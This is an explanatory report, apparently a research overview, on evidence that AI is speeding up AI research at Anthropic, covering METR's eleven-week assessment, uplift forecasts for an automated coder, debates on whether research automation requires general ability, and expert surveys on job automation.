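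That limit holds only if researchers keep doing the same work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When code takes little time to write, a team can test five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to test. Research could then more than double in speed even if AI helps only with code.

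### What is eight times as much code worth?

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster this made their research. In the simplest version of his calculation, coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and output depends equally on code and on everything else:

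research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. That figure hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. But if the two were needed in fixed proportions, as in the 40-hour project, researchers could use at most twice as much code. So Anthropic's staff are either benefiting from the code beyond that doubling or writing a lot that they don't need.

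Kwa thought some of Anthropic's code was padding. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, Kwa's rough middle figure, the real increase is 4.4 times and the speed-up is about 2.1 times. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would reduce the speed-up to 1.6 times. Kwa's best guess was around 2.5 times, and others at METR disagreed with him.

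Kwa also noticed that people at METR use AI to produce a lot of barely useful code that they wouldn't write by hand. Counting code is therefore a poor way to measure progress, though some code like this may help research a little, since a team can learn from an experiment even if nobody uses the code again.

### Can people tell how much faster they are?

Another approach is to ask AI companies' staff how much AI speeds up their work. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. By October 2026, staff voting in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa.

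METR had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have affected the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Controlled studies don't rely on people's impressions. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error in October, their real speed-up would be about 8 times, but nobody knows whether they did.

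A follow-up study found that AI sped developers up by 4% to 20%, but METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers stayed out of the study, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to risk having to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

These studies are a good reason to distrust surveys, but they can't show how much Claude helps Anthropic now, because the developers used much weaker AI and weren't doing AI research. METR's survey from May 2026 suggests that people distinguish the speed of their work from its value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

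### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is harder to dismiss because METR looked at how fast the models were improving instead of relying on people's impressions of their own speed.

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's AI. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

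The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the score used to rise by 15 points a year, improving 1.9 times as fast would mean a rise of about 28 points a year.

| METR's analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
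| Range under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when METR included models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The wider range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, which only accounts for errors in each model's score. The interval leaves out, for example, uncertainty about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks was distributed. METR had to assume a distribution, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

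The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting model. By Anthropic's own figures in April, the index was rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, released a few months later. With so few models, one unusually good model can look like a new trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, but that the newer internal models make this hard to believe.

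METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The redactions are the biggest problem for outsiders. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he isn't an independent reviewer.

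There is some reason to trust METR anyway. It is a nonprofit funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the credit should AI get?

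METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On the simplest reading, AI alone would then make Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the figure would be about 1.3.

METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

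AI progress can accelerate without any help from AI. Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and linked them to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People could have invented these models without any code written by AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests another cause. Chips for experiments are different from chips for training the final model, so METR could be right about training compute while extra experiments explain a lot. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

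software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles what Anthropic's researchers can do, and the company doubles its chips for experiments so that they can test their extra ideas. Software progress would then double, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the added chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The dispute is partly about whether to count AI's indirect effects. If Anthropic added chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration.

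### From faster models back to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the rate at which models improve, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the argument in three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, since AI may not deserve all the credit.
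2. Better software requires both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't change, doubling software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the researchers need even more help to keep up the pace, so Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

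This would be like every researcher at Anthropic doing ten days of work each day. Cotra points out that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up reported in the Slack polls. But the estimate is much lower if Anthropic has also added chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling both researchers' productivity and the chips for experiments doubles software progress, so the researchers would need to be only twice as productive. A speed-up of 2 to 10 times seems compatible with METR's findings.

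Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would stop AI from speeding up research, though a shortage could still limit the speedup later. If Tadepalli is right, even that conclusion is too strong, because compute for experiments was also growing.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its AI to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's work, rather than more compute, is causing the speedup.

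Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code it merged and made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under 2 for the speed-up. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be over 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", as Brinsa recounts.

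METR was right, because nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public wording therefore made Anthropic look further from its threshold than it had reason to believe it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

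At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet it. The next day it said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic's announcement is therefore mostly a forecast by people who can see the next models, not a second measurement like METR's.

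### When would this trend lead to an automated coder?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used uplift to estimate when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters tracked uplift minus one and assumed this difference doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo's median figures were a coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one starts at 1 and doubles to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so uplift itself reaches 3 after 5 months, 5 after 10 months, 9 after 15 months and 17 after 20 months. It passes 20 about a month later. As a formula:

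months = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date in spring 2028. The table changes one figure at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Change to Kokotajlo's figures | Months from August 2026 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as in Anthropic's April staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
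| Uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in METR's follow-up study | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| It doubles every 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is 4 and the doubling time is 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2, the doubling time is 10 months and the target is 32 | 73 | September 2032 |

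METR's assessment came out after this forecast. If Cotra is right that AI now makes researchers 10 times as productive, and AI helps with coding at least as much as with the rest of their work, then by the same formula an automated coder could arrive about five months after October, in spring 2027. But coding uplift is unlikely to have risen from 2 to 10 between August and October. More likely, one of the estimates is badly wrong.

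The doubling time is uncertain because it is estimated mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys. Taken at face value, the surveys imply a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model Mythos Preview was unusually far above the trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly because his colleagues expected slower growth. The real doubling time is longer if staff are overstating the gain by a growing factor. If they always claimed twice the real gain, the doubling time would be unaffected.

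The trend may also slow near the end, for the same reason that instant coding can't make the 40-hour project take less than 20 hours. If people still have to do 10% of the coding, AI can't make coding more than 10 times as fast. To reach an uplift of 20, AI has to take over at least 95% of the work, including whatever engineers currently find too difficult or risky to hand over. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

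## Does automating AI research require general ability?

AI companies still rely on people to plan long projects, notice misleading results and decide what is worth doing, and other offices rely on people for similar work. If AI can't replace researchers until it masters this work, it might be able to replace most other people who work on computers at about the same time. This is a good argument against expecting AI's research skill to get far ahead of its skill at office work, though it applies less to persuasion or military strategy.

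### Erdil and Barnett's argument

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They thought this idea came from imagining research as mostly abstract reasoning. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only 6, such as writing papers and grant applications, require only reasoning. They also had an AI model sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, with similar results.

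They concluded that an AI able to replace researchers would have to use ordinary software, coordinate with people, handle equipment and keep a complex project on track for a long time. AI would have taken over many routine jobs, such as those of retail workers, estate agents and IT staff, well before it could do all this.

Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, though. Several of the tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought needed more than reasoning involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory equipment, which AI researchers don't handle. But AI research is still broader than it looks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks, including watching training runs for faults and keeping large clusters of chips working. As an example of what benchmarks miss, it describes a researcher coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines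 of code and no clear test of success.

Erdil also thinks some of the most ordinary human abilities are the hardest for AI. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expects common sense and "agency", roughly the ability to pursue a goal without constant direction, to take longer than mathematics and coding. These abilities may have evolved over such a long time that people don't notice how complicated they are.

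Erdil and Barnett also claim that automating ordinary work will matter more than automating research. They estimate that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. They may be right about AI's effects, but that doesn't settle which skill AI will master first. Past research is also an imperfect guide to the effects of automating AI research, because successful AI research produces better AI, which can then do ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett reply that a shortage of computing power would probably stop AI research from accelerating dramatically by itself.

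### Where the argument could fail

The part of their case that bears on the order of skills has three premises:

1. To replace AI researchers, an AI needs all the important skills they use, including planning, judgement and coordination.
2. AI will master those skills later than coding and abstract reasoning.
3. The same missing skills are what keep AI from doing most other jobs on a computer.

If all three are true, an AI that can replace AI researchers will also be able, or nearly able, to do most other computer work. This holds even for an AI that is superb at coding, because a project still fails if nobody notices that the experiment measured the wrong thing.

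AI may not need all of a researcher's skills, however, because companies can reorganise research around what AI does well. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* gives the example of memos summarising results, which people need but AI agents might replace with some other way of sharing what they have learned. AI agents also don't need to interview job candidates or settle disputes over the order of authors on a paper. This removes some of the coordination that Erdil and Barnett had in mind, but an AI would still have to choose good experiments.

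A company could make up for an AI's poor judgement about which ideas to test by running more experiments, but this works much better for small models than for large ones. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI's. The researcher needs 10 experiments for an 89% chance of at least one success, and the AI needs about 110. If each experiment costs $640, as in Lin and colleagues' example of a small model, the AI's experiments cost about $70,000 instead of $6,400, which a leading company could easily afford. But if each experiment is a large training run that occupies all the available chips for a week, the AI needs more than two years instead of ten weeks.

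AI also has to take advantage of the extra attempts. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations spent less than half of their AI budget and stuck with approaches that weren't working.

The skills that AI still lacks for research may also not be the ones it lacks for other work. Good judgement can be limited to one field. A researcher who can tell from a graph that a training run is about to fail may not know which lawsuit an insurer should settle. An AI company can train its models on years of its own experiments, write down what its staff know, and rebuild its tools so that an agent can use them easily. This might produce an AI that can manage a six-month research project but not other projects of that length, such as an office move.

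Coding isn't the only computer work that can give an AI fast automatic feedback. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test that puts an AI in a small simulated company, with customer records, emails and spreadsheets, and gives it a request from the staff. A program then checks only whether the company's data ended up right, ignoring what the AI writes in reply. AI companies could use tests like this to train models on office work.

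The general skills that Erdil and Barnett emphasised are also improving. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game requires long stretches of planning without help. At the hardest setting, top human players still win about 85% of runs, compared with 20% for the best AI.

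These results make it less likely that AI will become far better at research than at other work. MIT researchers have also found that AI is improving at many workplace tasks at once rather than suddenly at a few (MIT Sloan, *How will AI automation hit*, 2026).

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right, AI research could still be the first power-relevant capability to become superhuman. Their argument is about when AI can do other jobs adequately. An AI that does a junior diplomat's work adequately would still be worse than the world's best negotiators, but it could already be better than any human at AI research. The hypothesis fails only if AI first surpasses the best humans at persuasion, hacking or another of these capabilities, and it doesn't have to do that to replace workers in ordinary jobs.

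### A gap inside every job

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, now expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

If they are right, whether AI is better at research or at office work may be the wrong question, since both include some tasks that are easy to check and some that aren't. In AI research, an agent can speed up a training program but can't yet carry out a good open-ended project. In an accounting firm, it might reconcile thousands of payments but give poor advice about whether to drop a difficult client. AI could become superhuman at the checkable tasks in both jobs and remain mediocre at the rest.

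It is less clear that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues base their view of AI research on the shadow evaluations, which can't show a trend until somebody repeats them. The group plans to do so regularly, partly because it takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

### How good is AI at ordinary work?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs by giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help.

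Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and again none met the standard for employees.

Other tests cover different kinds of work:

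- The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, explains. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.
- AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) designed to resemble real office work, involves projects that last several weeks. The AI has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, messages, meeting transcripts and other files, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.
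- GDPx has 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields where its makers expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including law, finance, chip design and AI self-improvement. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, give the latest scores.

| Test | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's staff tasks, October 2026 | 65% of requirements met, but no task up to standard | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
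| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 15.8% of projects at least as good as a professional's | Fable 5 |
| AA-Briefcase, June 2026 | Every requirement met on 3% of tasks | Fable 5 |
| AutomationBench, human resources tasks, late 2026 | 43% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GDPx, November 2026 | 19.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The scores vary so much partly because some tests give credit for each requirement and others only for a complete job. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and an AI has the same independent chance of meeting each. If that chance is 65%, the AI meets all ten only about 1.3% of the time. At 95% it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. AI could therefore go from failing almost every job to finishing most of them without a dramatic change in its underlying skill. The same applies to research projects, so we can't tell from today's failures whether AI will master those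 or other jobs first.

Epoch's test is more useful for comparing research with other work, because the same organisation set and graded all the tasks. The models did best at coding and data analysis. They were weaker at designing informative experiments, interpreting the results, and graphic design, where Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch now partly automates only one task from the project, making a basic chart, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

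So coding skill is ahead of general office skill, but research judgement doesn't seem to be. The evidence is weak because Epoch used only 11 tasks and is itself a research organisation. The same test at an insurance company would be better evidence about ordinary offices.

AI is also improving quickly at work outside research. On the Remote Labor Index, the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% between October 2025 and July 2026, though better software for running the agents probably contributed. Comparing AI's research ability in 2027 with its current ability at office work would therefore be a mistake.

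### Ability isn't the same as adoption

Even if AI learns research and office work at the same rate, AI companies may use it for research long before other employers use it for comparable work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's *A Multi-Dimensional Task Taxonomy* rates tasks from 923 occupations on how much thinking they require, how hard it is to put AI to work on them, and how far regulations restrict this. For example, an AI might know enough to approve a prescription but not be allowed to. AI research has few of these obstacles because the work is already on computers, nobody needs a licence to do it, and the people who decide whether to trust the AI also built it.

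Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a faster safe way to test new drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill people.

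Price also matters, because many tasks can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2, as Kan and colleagues point out. A company that pays its researchers very high salaries can easily justify it, but a small shop that wants help with its invoices may have to wait for a cheaper model. That wait could be short, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, according to an Epoch study summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, though using a chatbot every day is a much smaller step than letting an AI run a department.

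Suppose that in January 2028 a new model becomes equally good at AI research and at handling insurance claims. Its developer's researchers start using it that day. An insurer spends a year testing it and another year satisfying regulators and reorganising its staff. By the time it handles its first claim in 2030, the developer has used it to build several better models. AI research has changed before insurance, even though the model gained both skills at the same time. The early start could also make the newer models better at research than at claims, because they have had two years of corrections from researchers and hardly any from claims handlers.

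This is a problem for Erdil and Barnett's most reassuring prediction, that waves of automation would displace workers and change public opinion before AI transformed science or the economy, giving people plenty of warning. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions change slowly, AI could become capable of most office work without causing those waves of automation, even while AI companies use it to transform their own research. The public might then get as little warning as if AI had been good only at research.

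## Why did surveyed experts place AI researchers among the last jobs to be automated?

In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers predicted that machines would be able to drive trucks, sell goods in shops and perform surgery long before they could do AI research. These predictions are weaker evidence against the AI-research-first hypothesis than the respondents' knowledge of the job would suggest, because their answers contradict each other and some of their forecasts about mathematics were more than twenty years too late.

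### Three surveys, four jobs

The research group AI Impacts helped to run all three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent to researchers who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine learning conferences. It got 352 responses, a response rate of 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a journal in October 2025, reports the other two. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, so it had more respondents (2,778), with a response rate of 15%.

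The AI Impacts questionnaire (2022) asked how many years would pass "before the following present-day occupations will be fully automatable", and listed truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. A job counted as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a surgeon's job could count even if no hospital bought a robot to do it.

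In 2016 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of automating truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053. For AI research, the paper separates forecasts by the region where respondents were undergraduates, and the table converts these to calendar years.

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2029 | 2027 | 2026 |
| Retail salesperson | 2035 | 2036 | 2026 |
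| Surgeon | 2062 | 2057 | 2047 |
| AI researcher | 2096 | 2140 | 2125 |
| All jobs | 2147 | 2185 | 2120 |

The Asian forecasts can't all be right, because they have machines taking over every job five years before AI research, which is itself a job. The regional groups were small, since only 97 people in the whole survey answered the question about all jobs.

After 2016 the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier, while the forecasts for the other three jobs moved later. The AI researcher forecast changed especially fast between 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who gave dates, and excluding the most extreme answers, the average fell by about 22 years for AI researchers, 6 for surgeons, and 3 for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. In 2023 AI researcher still came last of the four jobs and after all 39 tasks in the survey, including solving a famous unsolved problem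 in mathematics.

Different people answered each survey, so some of the change in the forecasts may come from who took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted people from the 2016 survey but could match only 49 people's answers across the two.

### The same question, seventy years apart

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. In 2023, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks, but not until 2116 for occupations. The two answers should be similar, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

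The ranking of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts' occupation questions, so whatever made people give such late dates for occupations in general probably affected their answers about AI researchers too. Respondents who were asked about tasks in effect predicted that AI would be able to do everything an AI researcher does by 2047. David Owen of Epoch AI used the same reasoning in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). By his reading, over half of respondents gave at least a 50% chance of AI doing all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044.

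Nobody knows why the two forecasts differ so much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the journal article, suggests several possible reasons. People may think of an occupation, but not a task, as including physical work. They may also have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. The group asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, which may have made full automation seem further away.

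The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for dates or probabilities. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the automation of all tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. AI Impacts combined the two because it didn't know which was more accurate.

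The second method is especially unreliable for distant forecasts. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and read the 50% date off the curve. Suppose somebody gives AI a 10% chance of replacing AI researchers within 10 years, 19% within 20 years and 41% within 50 years. A curve through those points reaches 50% after about 66 years, even though the survey didn't ask about anything more than 50 years away. A forecast of 2096 or 2140 therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve.

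Respondents also seem to have found the question about their own job unusually hard. In 2023 they skipped the version that asked for dates more often than any other question, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

### How have the forecasts done so far?

The 2023 survey included several tasks that are part of an AI researcher's job, and some in mathematics and computer security. It's too early to judge the later forecasts, but AI has already done some of the tasks.

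| Task | Year with a 50% chance, as forecast in 2023 | Could AI do it by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model so that it scores better on a chosen benchmark | By 2028 | Yes. GPT-5.6 Sol did a harder version when it post-trained Luna |
| Find and fix a security flaw in widely used open-source software | By 2033 | Probably, given how good AI has become at hacking |
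| Replicate a machine learning paper | 2035 | Not reliably. Fable 5 couldn't match SDPO's results even with the paper |
| Study a given research question and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Not reliably. The graders rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Partly. AI can prove such theorems, but people still chose the problems in OpenAI's October results |
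| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | Yes, including the Riemann hypothesis |

The last forecast was wrong by 24 years. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI solved such a problem about three years after the survey closed, so even an immediate bestseller would have come only about three years earlier.

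The respondents badly underestimated AI at one kind of difficult intellectual work, where a program can often check the results. They may have made the same mistake about the engineering side of AI research. The table gives less reason to think they were wrong about open-ended research, which AI still does poorly. But poor performance in 2026 doesn't support a forecast of 2042 over one of 2028.

### Why did they put their own job last?

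The simplest explanation is that AI research is hard to automate, as the agents' poor judgement in the shadow evaluations suggests. If so, the respondents may have been right about the order in which jobs will be automated, even if they were wrong about the dates.

They may also have seen the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of other people's. An AI researcher knows how much judgement it takes to interpret a strange graph, but may imagine that a shop assistant mostly scans barcodes. AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In 2023, 91 of them named one in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, more than in any other, compared with 77 in the sciences, 56 in healthcare and 49 in management. They had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have influenced them, but the result is also what we would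 expect if people thought their own work was unusually hard to automate.

This could also explain why the forecast for AI researchers moved so much between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and respondents could try them on their own code. They had no similar way to check whether AI had improved at retail sales.

Respondents may also have been thinking about the hardest part of the job. A company that once needed 100 researchers might need only three, who choose the questions while AI does everything else. AI research there would have changed completely, but the occupation wouldn't be fully automatable. This would help explain why people gave a later date for the job than for writing a paper, since the paper task supplied the research question. It doesn't explain why AI research came after surgery, because surgeons' work has a hardest part too.

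Respondents may also have ignored the possibility that automated AI research would speed up everything else. In 2023, only 7.6% of them had given "a great deal" of thought to when AI would be able to do every task. But in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 299 respondents considered the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of these, 53% thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

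If respondents had thought harder about this feedback, they would have changed their dates more than their order. The feedback only becomes strong once AI can do much of the research, so it can't easily move AI research ahead of surgery. But it should shorten the gap between automating AI research and automating the remaining jobs. North American respondents in 2016 put 45 years between the two. That would be a very long time for tireless AI systems to do AI research without learning to do the remaining jobs, so most respondents probably didn't expect rapid feedback.

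### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews are better than surveys for learning which parts of the job people expect AI to take over. For his 2024 report, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four had helped develop large language models at leading companies or on major open-source projects. He asked them about their daily work, what AI would automate in the next five years, and how to test AI's research skills.

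They disagreed about how much would change:

- Two were pessimistic. They expected AI to help with easier coding but to do little for research. One participant thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit.
- Four expected AI assistants to keep getting better, but thought AI would fully automate few tasks.
- Two were extremely optimistic. They thought that within five years, researchers would describe an experiment in ordinary language and AI agents would write the code and run it.

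The optimists have done best so far, since Sol was able to run Luna's post-training only about two years later.

All eight expected automation of AI research over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on coming up with hypotheses or analysing results.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed a larger group of 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, who would get to use such systems, and the risks and possible rules.

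Seventeen of the 25 participants expected AI to get good at programming, become more autonomous and eventually do scientific research. One company researcher thought a model that was excellent at coding would already be close to excellent at machine learning research. But 15 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the main problem was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of ideas.

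Participants disagreed most about whether any major obstacle to automating AI research remained. People at leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often thought new breakthroughs would be needed first. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does, and described it as an enormous search through possible settings. A PhD student thought the most important ideas don't come from that kind of search, because nobody can tell beforehand which idea will transform the field.

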